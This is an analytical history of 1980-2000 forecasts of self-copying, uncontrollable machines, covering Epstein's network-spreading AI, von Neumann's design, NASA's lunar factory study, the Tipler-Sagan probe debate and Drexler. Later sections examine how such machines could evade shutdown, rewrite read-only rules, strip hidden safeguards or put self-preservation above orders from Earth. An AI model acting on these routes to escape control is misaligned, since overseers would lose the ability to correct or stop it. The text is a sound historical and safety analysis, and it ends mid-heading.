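# Early predictions of self-replicating, uncontrollable machine intelligence, 1980 to 2000

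## What did people predict about machine minds that copy themselves?

Between about 1980 and 2000, a number of scientists, engineers and novelists predicted that intelligent machines would one day copy themselves, change as they spread, and become impossible to switch off. They worked in fields as different as space engineering and computer security, and never formed a school of thought. The psychologist Robert Epstein gave one of the most compact versions of the idea, which covers most of what others argued at length. The journalist and science-fiction writer Charles Platt interviewed him for *What's It Mean to Be Human, Anyway?*, an article published in Wired in April 1995. Epstein said that a true artificial intelligence would want to replicate and protect itself, that its copies would spread through the Net, and that there would be no way to turn them off.

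### Epstein and the Loebner Prize

Epstein was a psychologist, not a computer scientist. He founded the Cambridge Center for Behavioral Studies in Massachusetts, a research centre for behaviourist psychology, where he led research on how people interact with computers. People in artificial intelligence knew him mainly as the organiser of the Loebner Prize, an annual contest in which judges exchange typed messages with hidden partners and try to tell the people from the programs. The contest was based on the mathematician Alan Turing's 1950 proposal that we should regard a computer as intelligent if it could pass for a human in open conversation. Hugh Loebner, a manufacturer of theatre equipment, put up the prize. Discover (1992) reported that the first program to pass an unrestricted test would win $100,000, and the competition would then end. By early 1993, according to Education Week (1993),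 Epstein had become chairman of psychology at National University in San Diego and still ran the contest.

The programs in the contest were poor. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) describes the first contest, held at Boston's Computer Museum on 8 November 1991, where Shieber was a referee. The prize committee knew that no program had a chance in open conversation, so it limited each exchange to one topic and forbade the judges to use "trickery or guile". Ten judges spent about seven minutes with each of six programs and two people. Five of them took the winning program, by Joseph Weintraub, for human. Its topic was "whimsical conversation", which excused any amount of nonsense, and much of its technique went back to ELIZA, a 1965 program that turned a user's words into questions. Epstein himself remarked after the event that "little progress has been made in the last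 twenty-five years". Shieber doubted that conclusion and thought the contest had no clear purpose.

The man who told Platt in 1995 that a self-copying machine mind "has to happen" had spent several years watching programs that could barely hold a conversation about dry martinis. His confidence must have come instead from his view of what any intelligent thing would want and from the growth of the network. Platt had competed in the contest himself in 1994 as one of the hidden humans. He won the title for the most convincing person, he said, by being moody, irritable and obnoxious.

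### The prediction, claim by claim

The relevant passages of the interview are in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database, a collection of forecasts about the Internet. They contain seven claims, and no single kind of evidence would settle them all.

1. A true AI will want to replicate itself and protect itself.
2. It will mutate "in some sense or other".
3. Copies will split off and replicate through the Net.
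4. The way out is a commercial clone. The makers copy the program to protect it, it has commercial value and so turns up in many places, and then somebody gets hold of a legitimate copy and adapts it slightly.
5. On a network with ten times the bandwidth of the one that existed in 1995, such an entity could easily multiply itself a millionfold, and people would barely notice.
6. There will be no way to turn the copies off, because they will be moving through wires at close to the speed of light.
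7. All this has to happen.

When Platt observed that Epstein's prediction sounded like a prophecy of doom, Epstein played down the danger. In their exchange, reproduced in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database, he said that there would be some difficulties but people would also gain a lot, perhaps an intelligence that could help them, and that they should start learning to live with the prospect. He preferred to compare such a machine to an alien arriving on Earth rather than to a virus. He also complained that no number of graduate students could keep up with 150 psychology journals, and said that a computer able to pass an unrestricted Turing test could do it easily. That remark, also in the database, is the closest he came to defining a "true AI", by which he seems to have meant a machine that could win Loebner's $100,000.

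He gave no date for any of it, so the seventh claim cannot be proved wrong by a missed deadline. It can only gain or lose support from evidence about the other six claims.

The six claims depend on each other less than they seem to in conversation. In the commercial clone story, people make the first copies, for backup and for sale, and a person makes the alteration that sets the program loose. Even if the first claim were false and the machine wanted nothing, somebody could still modify a copy so that it spread. A program might also "want" to copy itself, in whatever sense programs want things, but never get the chance because its owners kept it on one well-guarded machine. So a demonstration of a program copying itself on instruction would support the third claim but would be weak evidence for the first.

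The reason Epstein gave for the sixth claim is also odd. Signals in any electrical network, including a telephone network, travel at a large fraction of the speed of light, and this has never stopped an operator from cutting the power at one end. If the copies were hard to turn off, it would be because there were very many of them, in places with many different owners, and they could replace their losses faster than people could remove them. The sixth claim therefore depends largely on the fifth.

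Epstein returned to the subject twelve years later in his introduction to *Parsing the Turing Test*, a collection of essays he edited with Roberts and Beber. This time he explained why the machine would want to copy itself, which he had not done in the interview. He wrote that within milliseconds of coming into full existence, it would value that existence and, imitating the "evolutionary imperatives of its creators", copy itself into the Internet, which he called a nest that people were building for it without realising. In this account the machine escapes by its own action, without the commercial clone and the careless buyer. Epstein was still just as sure that the event would come, but he said he did not know what would follow, including whether the new mind would be malicious or benign. He also admitted that after meeting ELIZA nearly four decades earlier, he would have wrongly guessed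 that intelligent machines would arrive soon.

Epstein's reason is an analogy with living things, and it has a gap. Living things tend to preserve and reproduce themselves because those that did not left no descendants. A program that engineers have designed has no such ancestry, so it would have to acquire the tendency some other way. Epstein had a partial answer. He thought it unlikely that programmers would discover the rules of intelligence but "very possible" that they would build machines that learn and evolve as humans do. The analogy is stronger for machines built that way, but he did not argue the point further.

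### Four terms

*Self-replication* means that a machine or program makes a working copy of itself, including the instructions for making further copies. A car factory run entirely by robots does not replicate itself unless it can build another factory with the same ability. A program can meet this condition much more easily because its instructions are already stored as data, and copying data is one of the simplest things a computer does.

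Two kinds of self-replicating program, the worm and the virus, got their names in this period. *The Helminthiasis of the Internet* (Reynolds, 1989) gives definitions of both that are still useful. A *worm* is a program that can run independently, uses the resources of the computer it occupies, and can send a complete working version of itself to other machines. A *virus* is a piece of code that inserts itself into another program and cannot run until that program runs. Journalists of the time tended to use "virus" for both. By Reynolds' definitions, Epstein's machine mind would be a kind of worm, because it is a whole program that moves from one computer to the next.

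*Loss of control* is a state in which people can no longer correct, limit or stop an AI system. It is separate from self-replication. A company whose software backs itself up every night still controls that software, and people could lose control of a single large machine that never copied itself if they could not bring themselves to do without it. Epstein's prediction joins the two ideas because, in his account, copying puts the machine beyond human control.

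### The network in 1985 and 1995

The Internet, where copies could spread, grew roughly 2,500-fold in under ten years. In October 1985 it had 1,961 hosts, meaning computers with a registered address of their own, according to Lottor (1992), *Internet Growth (1981-1991)*. In January 1995 it had 4.9 million, according to Gray (1996), *Internet Growth*. Both figures need some care. Lottor regarded the automated surveys he began in 1986 as minimum counts, since some sites refused to be surveyed. The 1995 figure is too high, because many registered addresses had no working machine behind them. When the surveyors sent a test signal to one address in a hundred, the replies implied that only about 1.0 million machines were connected and answering.

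The lines between the machines had also improved. The main long-distance backbone in the United States was NSFNET, which the National Science Foundation set up in the mid-1980s to join its supercomputer centres. It first ran at 56,000 bits per second. It moved to 1.5 million bits per second in July 1988, and a third version was completed in 1992, according to *20th Anniversary of First National High-Speed Network* (2008) by Merit Network, the Michigan consortium that managed the backbone. Merit's press release *Merit Retires NSFNET Backbone Service* gives the third version's speed as 45 million bits per second. Desktop computers improved more slowly. Intel's 80386 processor of 1985 ran at about 16 million cycles a second and its Pentium chips of early 1995 at around 100 million, although the newer chips also did more in each cycle.

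Nobody knew how large a "true AI" would be. The table shows how long it would take to send one copy over an otherwise empty backbone line, using 100 megabytes as a purely illustrative size.

| Line | Speed (bits per second) | Time for one copy |
|---|---|---|
| First NSFNET backbone, mid-1980s | 56,000 | about 4 hours |
| Second backbone, 1988 | 1.5 million | about 9 minutes |
| Third backbone, 1992 | 45 million | about 18 seconds |
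| Epstein's tenfold increase | 450 million | about 2 seconds |

Epstein's condition of a tenfold increase was modest. The backbone had become about 800 times faster in well under a decade, and engineers in 1995 would have expected another tenfold increase.

Epstein's millionfold multiplication would take only twenty rounds if every copy made one more copy each round, but the copies would need computers to run on. In January 1995 only about a million machines on the whole Internet answered a signal, so a million copies, at one per machine, would have occupied all of them. More bandwidth would speed up the copying but would not increase the number of computers that accept a copy. People might also have noticed the copying more than he suggested. A million copies of 100 megabytes, sent one after another down a single line at Epstein's improved speed, would fill that line for about three weeks.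 Copies passing between neighbouring machines on local networks would spread much faster and burden the long-distance lines less, so the claim is not absurd, but it needed more than the factor of ten that Epstein gave it.

The recorded number of machines on the Internet was growing quickly. In March 1995, *Current User Growth of the Internet* (Rutkowski, 1995) put the increase at 9,500 hosts a day. Gray's figures support this, showing a rise from 4.9 to 6.6 million hosts between January and July. Over the same six months, the estimated number of machines that responded rose only from 1.0 to 1.1 million.

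Merit and its partners ended the NSFNET service, the Internet's central backbone, on 25 April 1995, the same month that Platt's article appeared. Their staff turned off the switching equipment the following night. The project's final report, *NSFNET*, counts more than 50,000 connected networks by then, up from 217 in July 1988. These networks kept working because the operators had already moved the traffic to commercial providers. The episode supports Epstein's sixth claim more than his others, because by 1995 no single organisation in the United States ran a backbone whose closure would have shut the Internet down.

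### The older fear of takeover

By 1980, the fear that machines would displace people was more than a century old. In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, signing himself Cellarius, published a letter in a New Zealand newspaper under the title *Darwin Among the Machines*. He wrote that humans were creating their own successors and would one day be to machines what the horse and the dog are to man. He called for the destruction of every machine, and added that if this had become impossible, people had already raised "a race of beings whom it is beyond our power to destroy". Yet Butler assumed that humans would control the breeding of machines, at least until machines developed reproductive organs, which he could hardly imagine. In two BBC talks of 1951, Alan Turing said that even if people could keep thinking machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, the species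 should feel greatly humbled. He said we should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*. He expected them to do so by outthinking people and sharpening their wits on one another, not by copying themselves. Other writers did imagine machines that reproduce, and Taylor and Dorin, in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, found that takeover was the most prominent theme in such work from the 1860s to the 1950s. The first small artificial systems able to reproduce themselves also appeared in the 1950s. The 1980s added a working network on which copies could travel, and programs that copied themselves from one computer to another without the owners' permission.

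## Why were self-copying machines thought possible, and why dangerous?

By 1980, people who argued that a machine could copy itself could cite a design more than thirty years old. The Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann presented it at a symposium in September 1948 and published it as *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* (1951). His design contradicted the common-sense view that a machine must be more complicated than the things it makes, as a lathe is more complicated than the screws it produces. If that were true of every machine, each generation of copies would be simpler than the one before, and the copying would soon stop.

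### Von Neumann's design

Von Neumann imagined a machine floating in a reservoir full of simple parts, of about a dozen kinds. It has three working units.

- The constructor, A, reads a description of any machine and builds that machine from the loose parts.
- The copier, B, duplicates a description without acting on it, much as an office device might read one punched tape and punch another just like it.
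- The controller, C, runs the other two in order. It has A build the machine in the description, has B copy the description, puts the copy into the new machine and releases it.

Von Neumann called the three units together D. The last step is to write a description of D and insert it into D. When the machine runs, A builds a second D, B copies the description, and C inserts the copy into the new D. The offspring is identical to the parent, including its description.

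The design avoids an infinite regress, in which a machine's plan of itself would have to include a plan of the plan, and so on, because the description covers only D, the machine without its description. The constructor carries out the description as a set of instructions, and the copier then duplicates it without interpreting it. *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter in a history of self-reproducing machines, treats this double use of the description as the fundamental point of the design. The argument is not circular, because D is complete before anyone writes its description.

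The same trick works in English. Anyone who obeys this instruction will write out the instruction itself: *Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"*

Von Neumann remarked that the description functions roughly as a gene does. He also saw that the scheme allows for mutation. If the description covers D plus some other machine, F, each parent builds an F as well as a copy of itself. A random change in the part that describes D will usually leave the offspring unable to reproduce, but if the change is in the part that describes F, the offspring still reproduces and passes on the altered F. Some later writers worried that copies might change as they spread, a possibility that had been in the theory since 1948.

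Because the constructor follows whatever description it receives, it can also build machines larger and more complex than itself. Von Neumann concluded that machines below a certain threshold of what he called "complication" can make only simpler machines, while those above it can make their equals or superiors. He had no way to measure complication, though in lectures the following year he guessed that the minimum number of parts was in the millions.

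Von Neumann showed that it is logically possible for a line of machines to improve, but not that any particular line would. Even above the threshold, a constructor builds a more complex machine only when it has a more complex description, and the extra complexity must come from a human designer, a lucky mutation, or a machine that can design. In a later manuscript, von Neumann asked whether such machines could progress from less efficient types to more efficient ones, but he left the question largely open because he could not say precisely what "efficient" should mean.

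He had also left out most of the engineering. *From Idea to Reality* points out that the design has no fuel supply and no means of repairing itself. Von Neumann's one detailed version, which is set on a grid instead of in a reservoir, takes up about 200,000 squares, and nobody ran even a simplified form of it on a computer until 1995. The largest gap is that the reservoir supplies finished parts, while a real factory on the Moon would have to dig up rock and refine it before it had any parts to assemble. A program on a network has a much easier task, because the memory and processors it needs already exist in other computers.

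### How fast copies multiply

NASA became interested in self-copying machines because of the cost of sending equipment into space. In June 1979, its advisory council held a workshop at Woods Hole, Massachusetts. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes an example that one group there worked through, in which a plant had to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, starting from a single 100-ton payload. This would take 6,000 years if the plant made only solar cells, but less than 20 if it could also copy itself.

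The arithmetic behind this gap is sound. The figure of 6,000 years implies that one plant makes about 170 tons of cells a year. Suppose that the plant and its copies spend the first twelve years only copying themselves, doubling in number each year. There are then 4,096 plants, which together make about 680,000 tons a year, so they finish the job in another eighteen months. Even if each doubling took a year and a half, the whole project would take just under 20 years.

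The result depends heavily on that doubling time, which nobody could measure because no such machine had been built. At about the same time, Robert Freitas, an engineer who joined NASA's study the following year, designed a self-copying space probe in enough detail to list the 84 chemical elements it would need. Freitas and Merkle report that the probe's factory would double in 53.7 years. At that pace, making the solar cells would take about four centuries, even if the factory switched from copying itself to production at the best time. That is far less than 6,000 years, but still too long for any government to fund.

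Robert Frosch, the head of NASA, was more hopeful. He said in a speech in September 1979 that the technology was already available and that development would take "a decade or so". NASA then paid for a ten-week study at the University of Santa Clara in the summer of 1980. The study's leaders had meant to avoid full self-replication because it was controversial, but Frosch came in the third week and pressed for it, and four members formed their own team. They proposed starting with a computer and mechanical arms that would assemble a second computer and set of arms from ready-made units, then working down in stages to raw materials. NASA's new leadership, which arrived in 1981, did not fund the plan.

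The study's report gave a formula for the growth of such a population:

N = exp(T/t)

Here N is the number of units, T is the time since the first one started work, and t is the time one unit takes to copy itself. The results differ greatly from those of simple doubling, even when copying takes one year in both cases.

| Years | Doubling once a year | N = exp(T/t), with t = 1 year |
|---|---|---|
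| 1 | 2 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 22,026 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 485 million |

With simple doubling, a new unit does nothing until it is complete at the end of the year. The formula assumes continuous growth, in which every fraction of a unit contributes as soon as it exists. If the population grew by a twelfth each month, it would multiply by 2.61 in a year. As the steps get smaller, the yearly multiplier rises towards *e*, or about 2.718. Over twenty years, continuous growth would produce more than 460 times as many units as simple doubling.

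The right assumption depends on the machine. A robot that cannot work until it is complete will follow the doubling column, while a factory that uses each new furnace immediately will come closer to the formula. Both columns leave out breakdowns and shortages, so they are upper limits on growth and poor forecasts.

The study's report did include one limit, which is travel. Copies in the middle of a crowd have no free sites around them, so the population can grow only at its edge, and the edge can move no faster than the copies do. In that case the number of units can be no greater than

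N = (4/3)πd(VT)³

where V is the speed of travel and d is the number of usable sites in each unit of volume. Under this limit, twice the time gives only eight times the population. The report found that travel would hardly matter on a planet, where the edge of a population with a one-year copying time would never need to advance more than a few metres an hour. Inside the solar system about 100 metres a second would be enough. Only between the stars would the exponential curve soon hit the limit.

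### Tipler against Sagan and Newman

The first long scientific debate about whether anyone should build such machines also concerned interstellar probes. The computer scientist Michael Arbib seems to have been the first to propose self-copying probes in the scientific literature, in 1974, and he immediately asked, "What if they start to mutate?" In 1980 Frank Tipler, a mathematical physicist at Berkeley, used the idea to argue that humans are the only intelligent species in the galaxy.

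Tipler argued that a species able to send radio messages between stars must have rockets at least as good as ours, and has or will soon have computers good enough to run a self-copying constructor with human-level intelligence. It could send this machine to a nearby star, where the machine would mine asteroids and comets, build copies of itself and its rocket, and send them on. He estimated that three slow probes would make failure very unlikely, and that the builders would pay only for those three, about three billion dollars in total, or a tenth of what the Apollo programme cost.

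Tipler then calculated how fast the probes could spread. At a twentieth of the speed of light, a probe would need 100 years to cover the five light years between neighbouring stars, and he allowed another 100 years for it to build its copies. The edge of the explored region would advance five light years every 200 years and cross the galaxy in 4 million years. With the chemical rockets of 1980, the journey would take 300 million years. Both times are much shorter than the galaxy's age of more than 10 billion years. If anyone had ever sent such probes, they should be here, and Tipler saw no sign of them.

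In his case, travel time limits how fast the probes spread. If they doubled every 200 years and could appear anywhere without travelling, there would be one for each of the galaxy's about 100 billion stars after 37 generations, or 7,400 years. Because they have to travel between stars, it takes millions of years instead.

The astronomer Carl Sagan and his colleague William Newman replied in 1983. They argued that a wise civilisation would never build self-replicating probes, because a mutation might lead the probes to attack their makers' home world or to ignore any limit on their numbers. In the second case, the probes would spread until they had turned all the matter in the galaxy into more probes. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, calls this argument "voluntary refrainment".

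According to Wiley, Tipler's original paper anticipated this objection. It granted that mutation was a danger but argued that engineers, unlike evolution, could design against it, so that any altered copy would never start working. Wiley suggests that a simple checksum might do. A checksum is a short number calculated from a longer set of data. If the data change, the number almost always changes too, so the machine can detect the error and not run. A rough calculation supports him. A 32-bit checksum misses about one random error in 4.3 billion, so even if all 100 billion copies in a galaxy-wide mission contained an error, only about 23 would go undetected. A longer checksum would reduce that number to almost zero.

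But a checksum protects only the stored description, and something has to do the checking. Von Neumann raised this problem in 1948, in the discussion after his talk. He said that one machine can always check another for errors, but then nothing checks the first machine, and adding a third only moves the problem. A checksum also can't catch a mistake in the original design. If a probe's rule for when to stop copying is wrong, every accurate copy will contain the same wrong rule.

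Wiley's other defence is a comparison with the human body, where cells divide about 10,000 trillion times in a lifetime. That is 100,000 times the number of copies needed for a mission to every star, yet many people never get cancer. Wiley infers that the risk of a runaway probe should be about a hundred-thousandth of one person's risk of cancer, even before any engineering to reduce it. He assumes that a cell and an interstellar factory are equally likely to go wrong each time they reproduce, for which there is no evidence. He also ignores that a runaway probe could keep spreading through the galaxy, while a tumour stops growing when its patient dies.

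Later engineers have trusted counters more. Ellery (2022), in *The prospect of von Neumann probes*, describes a proposal to copy the Hayflick limit, the number of times a normal human cell can divide before it stops. Each probe would carry a counter that shortened with every generation, and its memory would degrade when the count ran out. Ellery estimates that colonising the galaxy would take 24 generations, so a low limit would not spoil the mission. Cancer cells, however, evade their own limit, and Ellery accepts that the probes would need several layers of protection, some of which nobody has worked out yet.

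Mutation might also stop the probes instead of making them uncontrollable. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that small inaccuracies in the components would build up over generations until the probes broke down, so each civilisation's probes would spread only through a small sphere around it. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) counters that error-correcting codes would prevent this. That is convincing for the stored description but less so for the hardware, since no code can repair a worn cutting tool that is making the next one. Others have suggested that mutant probes would prey on the rest. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) tested that idea with the equations ecologists use for predators and prey, and found that the probes still multiplied exponentially. Marinko (2026),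 a metallurgist, writes in *What the Comments Taught Me* that he thinks the obstacle lies more in manufacturing than in physics.

Sagan and Newman's reply is a weak explanation of the empty sky because it needs every civilisation in the galaxy's history to have been prudent. A single reckless one could have filled the galaxy with probes. Tipler's conclusion that there are no other civilisations is not secure either, because the absence of probes fits equally well if the machines are too hard to build or break down before travelling far. Even Freitas, who had designed such a machine, called the inference a sophism in *There Is No Fermi Paradox* (1985).

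Sagan and Newman's argument is much stronger, though, as a warning to anyone about to build such a machine. Nobody in the dispute thought uncontrolled copying would be harmless, but they disagreed about whether the makers could rule it out in advance. The proposed safeguards deal with random errors far better than with bad designs.

Tipler's probes were also supposed to be as intelligent as people. Wiley thinks this makes them safer, because a brilliant machine would notice when one of its offspring was dangerously abnormal. He argues that if we cannot imagine a group of wise human explorers turning into a cancer, we should not imagine it of the probes. But he assumes what he needs to prove, that an intelligent machine would share its makers' idea of what is abnormal. If a probe did not share that idea, its intelligence would make it harder to stop.

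### Drexler's two dangers

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler applied the idea of runaway replication to molecular machines. His popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986) described assemblers, hypothetical machines the size of large molecules that would build objects almost atom by atom. A suitable assembler could build another assembler. In Drexler's example, each one takes 1,000 seconds to copy itself, so ten hours allow 36 doublings, which turn one machine into more than 68 billion. In less than two days the copies would outweigh the Earth, though Drexler added that the bottle of chemicals they lived in would run dry long before then.

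Drexler feared a replicator that could survive outside the bottle. Bacteria find their own food, and a tougher artificial version might do the same, spread on the wind like pollen and destroy the living world within days. People who followed the subject called this the "gray goo" problem. Sagan and Newman had worried chiefly about mutation, but Drexler thought one accident with a sufficiently hardy design would be enough, even without mutation. He suggested that researchers do their early work with assemblers inside tiny sealed laboratories that would destroy their contents if anyone tried to open them.

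In the same chapter, Drexler warned about artificial intelligence as a separate danger. A replicator could be no smarter than crabgrass and still win by numbers. AI systems, he thought, might out-think whole societies and, depending on their goals, gather enough knowledge and power to displace people. This argument did not depend on the systems copying themselves. He also feared what governments might do with both technologies, since a state that had them would no longer need most of its citizens. Nine years later, Epstein's prediction combined the replicator and the intelligent machine, which Drexler had described separately.

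Drexler later abandoned much of his argument about replicators. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, a 2004 paper with Chris Phoenix, he argued that molecular manufacturing did not need free-living replicators. Machinery fixed in place inside a factory could do the work, and could even make more factories, but it could not run wild because it would depend on people for materials and instructions. A replicator that could live on materials from its surroundings would be very difficult to design and of little use to industry, so it was unlikely to come about by accident. He did not rule one out, and a determined group might still build one as a weapon. The same year, he told *Nature* that he wished he had never used the term "gray goo".

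The revision goes back to von Neumann's reservoir of parts. A machine that can copy itself only where someone supplies the parts remains under that person's control, however fast it multiplies, but it becomes dangerous when it can find the parts itself.

Drexler's view of how artificial intelligence would develop changed more than his level of concern about it. His 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, questioned the assumption that very capable AI must be a single agent with its own aims. He expected AI to develop as a large collection of services, each built for a limited task, with some built to improve other services. He wrote that people could still build dangerous agents from these services or misuse the services themselves.

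## Could a self-copying machine always be switched off?

People can stop a machine that depends on them for parts by withholding the parts. But the engineers in NASA's 1980 summer study wanted a factory on the Moon that would need almost nothing from Earth, and some of them went on to ask whether anyone could be sure of turning it off.

### Frosch and the lunar factory

Freitas and Merkle's account begins with a committee under Carl Sagan, which met in 1977 and 1978 and concluded that NASA was 5 to 15 years behind the leading edge of computer science. Robert Frosch and William Nierenberg, who chaired the agency's advisory council, then set up the 1979 Woods Hole workshop to encourage wilder thinking. Frosch later called its origins "something of a 'put up job'", and he spent most of his time there with the group that worked on self-copying factories. In his speech that September, he credited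 the physicist Freeman Dyson with the idea of sending one machine to build the rest. Freitas and Merkle write that Dyson was perhaps one of the earliest scientists to voice concern about such machines, in a 1972 lecture.

In June 1980, 23 scientists, NASA staff and science-fiction writers spent a week at Pajaro Dunes, on the Californian coast, discussing missions for the next hundred years. According to NASA's introduction to the summer study, which opened the day after the meeting ended, the self-copying lunar factory seemed to excite them most. Rodger Cliff, Robert Freitas, Richard Laing and Georg von Tiesenhausen formed the study's team on replicating systems. Laing had spent much of the 1970s on the theory of self-copying machines, and von Tiesenhausen, a veteran of the German V-2 rocket programme, worked at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Freitas says the team began as a breakaway,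 but the introduction lists it as one of four teams and doesn't mention this. Because Freitas was describing his own team, he may have exaggerated a little.

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes a team's plan for NASA to land a 100-ton "seed" factory on the Moon early in the 21st century. The factory would make useful products and copies of itself from lunar soil, and engineers on Earth could reprogram it by remote control. The team first wanted to demonstrate self-replication with robots built from ready-made units, which it expected to take about five years and cost between $5 million and $50 million. The first robot would assemble a second, copy its own software onto a diskette, put the diskette into the new robot and press the start button. The second robot would then build a third, to prove that the copies could also reproduce. The team did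 not want the robots' computers wired together, because spectators might then see one system getting bigger instead of a parent and its child.

Freitas and Merkle suspect that institutional resistance encouraged NASA's new leadership to refuse the money. The resistance predated the study. Early in 1980 the magazine Omni had reported that Frosch's speech embarrassed some NASA officials, who said in private that the agency had no in-depth plan for self-replicating robots. Von Tiesenhausen later submitted a proposal for further work, without result. By June 1983 Frosch had left the agency, and he wrote to Freitas that he knew of nobody working seriously on the subject. Fear of losing control does not appear among the reasons the work stopped, but because it stopped, nobody tried out the team's ideas about control on a real factory.

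### Rules that a machine could rewrite

The team discussed control in the part of the report about the future of human evolution. They treated intelligence and copying as separate dangers. They thought artificial intelligences might become adversaries whether or not they reproduced, and self-replicating systems might become a threat even if they were stupid.

The team started with the problem of telling a machine what to do. People would want intelligent machines to do what is good for them, even when they had forgotten to define "good" or did not know how. The team imagined a literal-minded idiot at the controls of a bulldozer who, when told to drive it into the parking lot, does so even if the lot is full of cars.

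The team thought Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, from his 1950 book *I, Robot*, were an excellent account of what people need but no help in achieving it. Under these laws, a robot must not harm a human being or let one come to harm. It must obey orders unless that would cause such harm, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two laws. A robot cannot avoid harming people unless it can recognise harm, and the team argued that this would require common sense, intelligence and consciousness, none of which anyone knew how to build in 1980.

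They feared that growing complexity alone might make computers conscious before anyone had given them common sense or the rule against harm, and that the outcome "could be catastrophic for mankind". This is the weakest step in the argument, because they did not explain what consciousness would add to the danger. The bulldozer driver wrecks the cars because he lacks common sense, and an unconscious machine that lacked it would do the same damage.

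The team argued much more convincingly that a machine could change such rules even if engineers learned to build them in. A factory that has to survive and reproduce in largely unstructured surroundings, far from any technician, must be able to reprogram itself to some extent. The team considered three ways to protect the rules.

The most obvious way to protect the rules is to put them in permanent, read-only hardware. The team argued that clever software can get around such hardware in a large system, and that a factory skilled at handling objects could rewire itself. Another way is to spread the rules so widely through the machine that it could never understand enough of itself at once to find them. The team doubted this would help either. The last is to leave the rules out of the machine's stored description of itself, so that it would not know they were there.

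They countered this by citing Laing, who had shown in the 1970s that a machine could copy itself without being given a description of itself, which von Neumann's machine needed. Laing's machine first builds a small analyser, which travels over its parent, identifies the type and position of every component, and reports back. The parent then builds a duplicate from the report. Because the analyser works through the machine piece by piece, it avoids the old objection that a part can never comprehend the whole. An inspection of this kind would also find any hidden component.

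The same chapter's list of 28 things that machines can do in theory makes the hidden rule look even less safe. A machine can compare its stored description with the results of an inspection, note any differences, and sometimes correct them. A safeguard that is present in the machine but missing from its description would look like a fault, so ordinary maintenance might remove it even if the machine was not trying to escape control. Any copy built from the description would also lack the safeguard, a drawback that the team did not mention.

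Laing's result has limits. His designs were logical ones, made of idealised components that an inspecting arm can always identify. The team granted that, besides identifying its components, the machine would have to analyse their functions. But a factory that does its own repairs already needs much of that knowledge.

They concluded that it was nearly impossible to guarantee the good behaviour of an intelligent self-replicating machine, just as it is with people. They added that people could teach machines right and wrong, and that machines would probably keep to a moral standard more faithfully than humans do. They gave no reason for this confidence, which seems to conflict with the argument that a machine can rewrite its own rules. The two can be partly reconciled. A machine has a reason to remove a rule that obstructs its goals, but it has no such reason to remove a rule against harm if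 avoiding harm is one of those goals. The difficulty is then finding out whether the teaching has worked.

The team also said little about what would lead a machine to change its rules, apart from remarking that very advanced systems might need "primitive survival instincts" to work alone. A follow-up paper, von Tiesenhausen's *Management and Control of Self-Replicating Systems* (1982), gives a clearer idea of where the motive might come from. Von Tiesenhausen wrote that a control system's fundamental task was to keep its factory fully functional in all foreseeable circumstances, and that this would nominally override every other requirement. Asimov had put self-preservation last, but von Tiesenhausen had a sound practical reason to put it first, since the whole purpose of the factory was to avoid sending repair crews to the Moon. Unless its designers made an exception for orders from Earth,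 a controller with that priority would treat a shutdown as another disturbance to correct. The urge to survive comes here from an ordinary reliability specification, whereas Epstein would later derive it from imitation of living things.

### Limits on numbers

If people could not be certain of a machine's rules, they might at least limit the number of machines. The team proposed putting a counter in the machine's "genetic" instructions that would count generations and stop the copying after a set number. If every factory builds two more and the counter allows ten generations after the first factory, the total reaches 2,047 and stays there. But if the counter sticks in a single factory and its descendants inherit the fault, that line keeps multiplying after all the others have stopped.

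They also proposed a radio signal from Earth that could cut the main power line of one factory, a group, or all of them. They expected this to be comparatively easy because a factory produces its energy in one place and distributes it, while a living body produces energy in every cell. Von Tiesenhausen's design centralizes power further, with one solar plant supplying a whole field of factories by cable or microwave.

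Other requirements in the same chapter could make the factories harder to switch off. The team wanted them to work out their own power needs, build new power sources, and resist corrupting signals and commands from outside. A factory would therefore have to tell false commands from genuine ones, with checks strict enough to stop outsiders from shutting it down but not so strict that they also stop its owners.

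The team was less confident about machines much smaller than factories, weighing between about 100 kilograms and 10 tons. They thought it might become almost physically impossible to keep control once a large population of these existed. For example, if a million small machines each had a radio cut-off that worked 9,999 times in 10,000, the signal would stop all but about a hundred of them. If the survivors doubled every year, there would be a million again in a little over 13 years. If the fault that saved them was part of their stored instructions, sending the signal again would do nothing.

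For such cases the team suggested predators. These would be machines that hunted one kind of replicator, or a "universal destructor" that took apart any foreign machine it met and stockpiled the pieces. They argued that a steady supply of predators could control an exponentially growing population, provided that destruction was much faster than copying. This is true only if the hunt begins early enough. Suppose that engineers start with no predators and add *a* of them every year, that each dismantles *k* machines a year, and that the prey grow continuously at a rate *r*. The predators win only if the number of prey at the start, N₀, satisfies

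N₀ < ak/r²

For prey that double every year, *r* is about 0.69. If one predator can dismantle 50 machines a year, ten new predators a year are just enough to eliminate a population that starts at 1,000. If the engineers wait ten years, the population will have passed a million and they will need nearly 10,000 new predators a year. Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that predators find prey as easily when few are left as when there are many. The team admitted that the predators would need careful control themselves, and preferred to build limits into the replicators from the beginning, such as making them infertile when crowded or having them report to a central facility for dismantling.

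Von Tiesenhausen also suggested that once a factory had made its planned number of copies, it could take apart its reproductive machinery and use the pieces for production. He wanted it to be able to convert part of the production plant back if more growth became necessary, so it could resume copying itself.

He divided control of the factory into three layers. One regulated its internal workings, another met outside events with stored responses, and an optional third could reason and make decisions in situations nobody had foreseen. He wanted to block this third layer from all the internal controls, mainly to keep it from interfering with vital functions, but he did not explain how to enforce the block. The summer team's reasoning about read-only hardware suggests that a clever enough layer might find a way round it. He was one of the factory's designers, yet eighteen months after the summer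 study his paper still ended with a list of unanswered questions, including how far people should be able to intervene, at what points in the system, and in what form.

### Later proposals for physical machines

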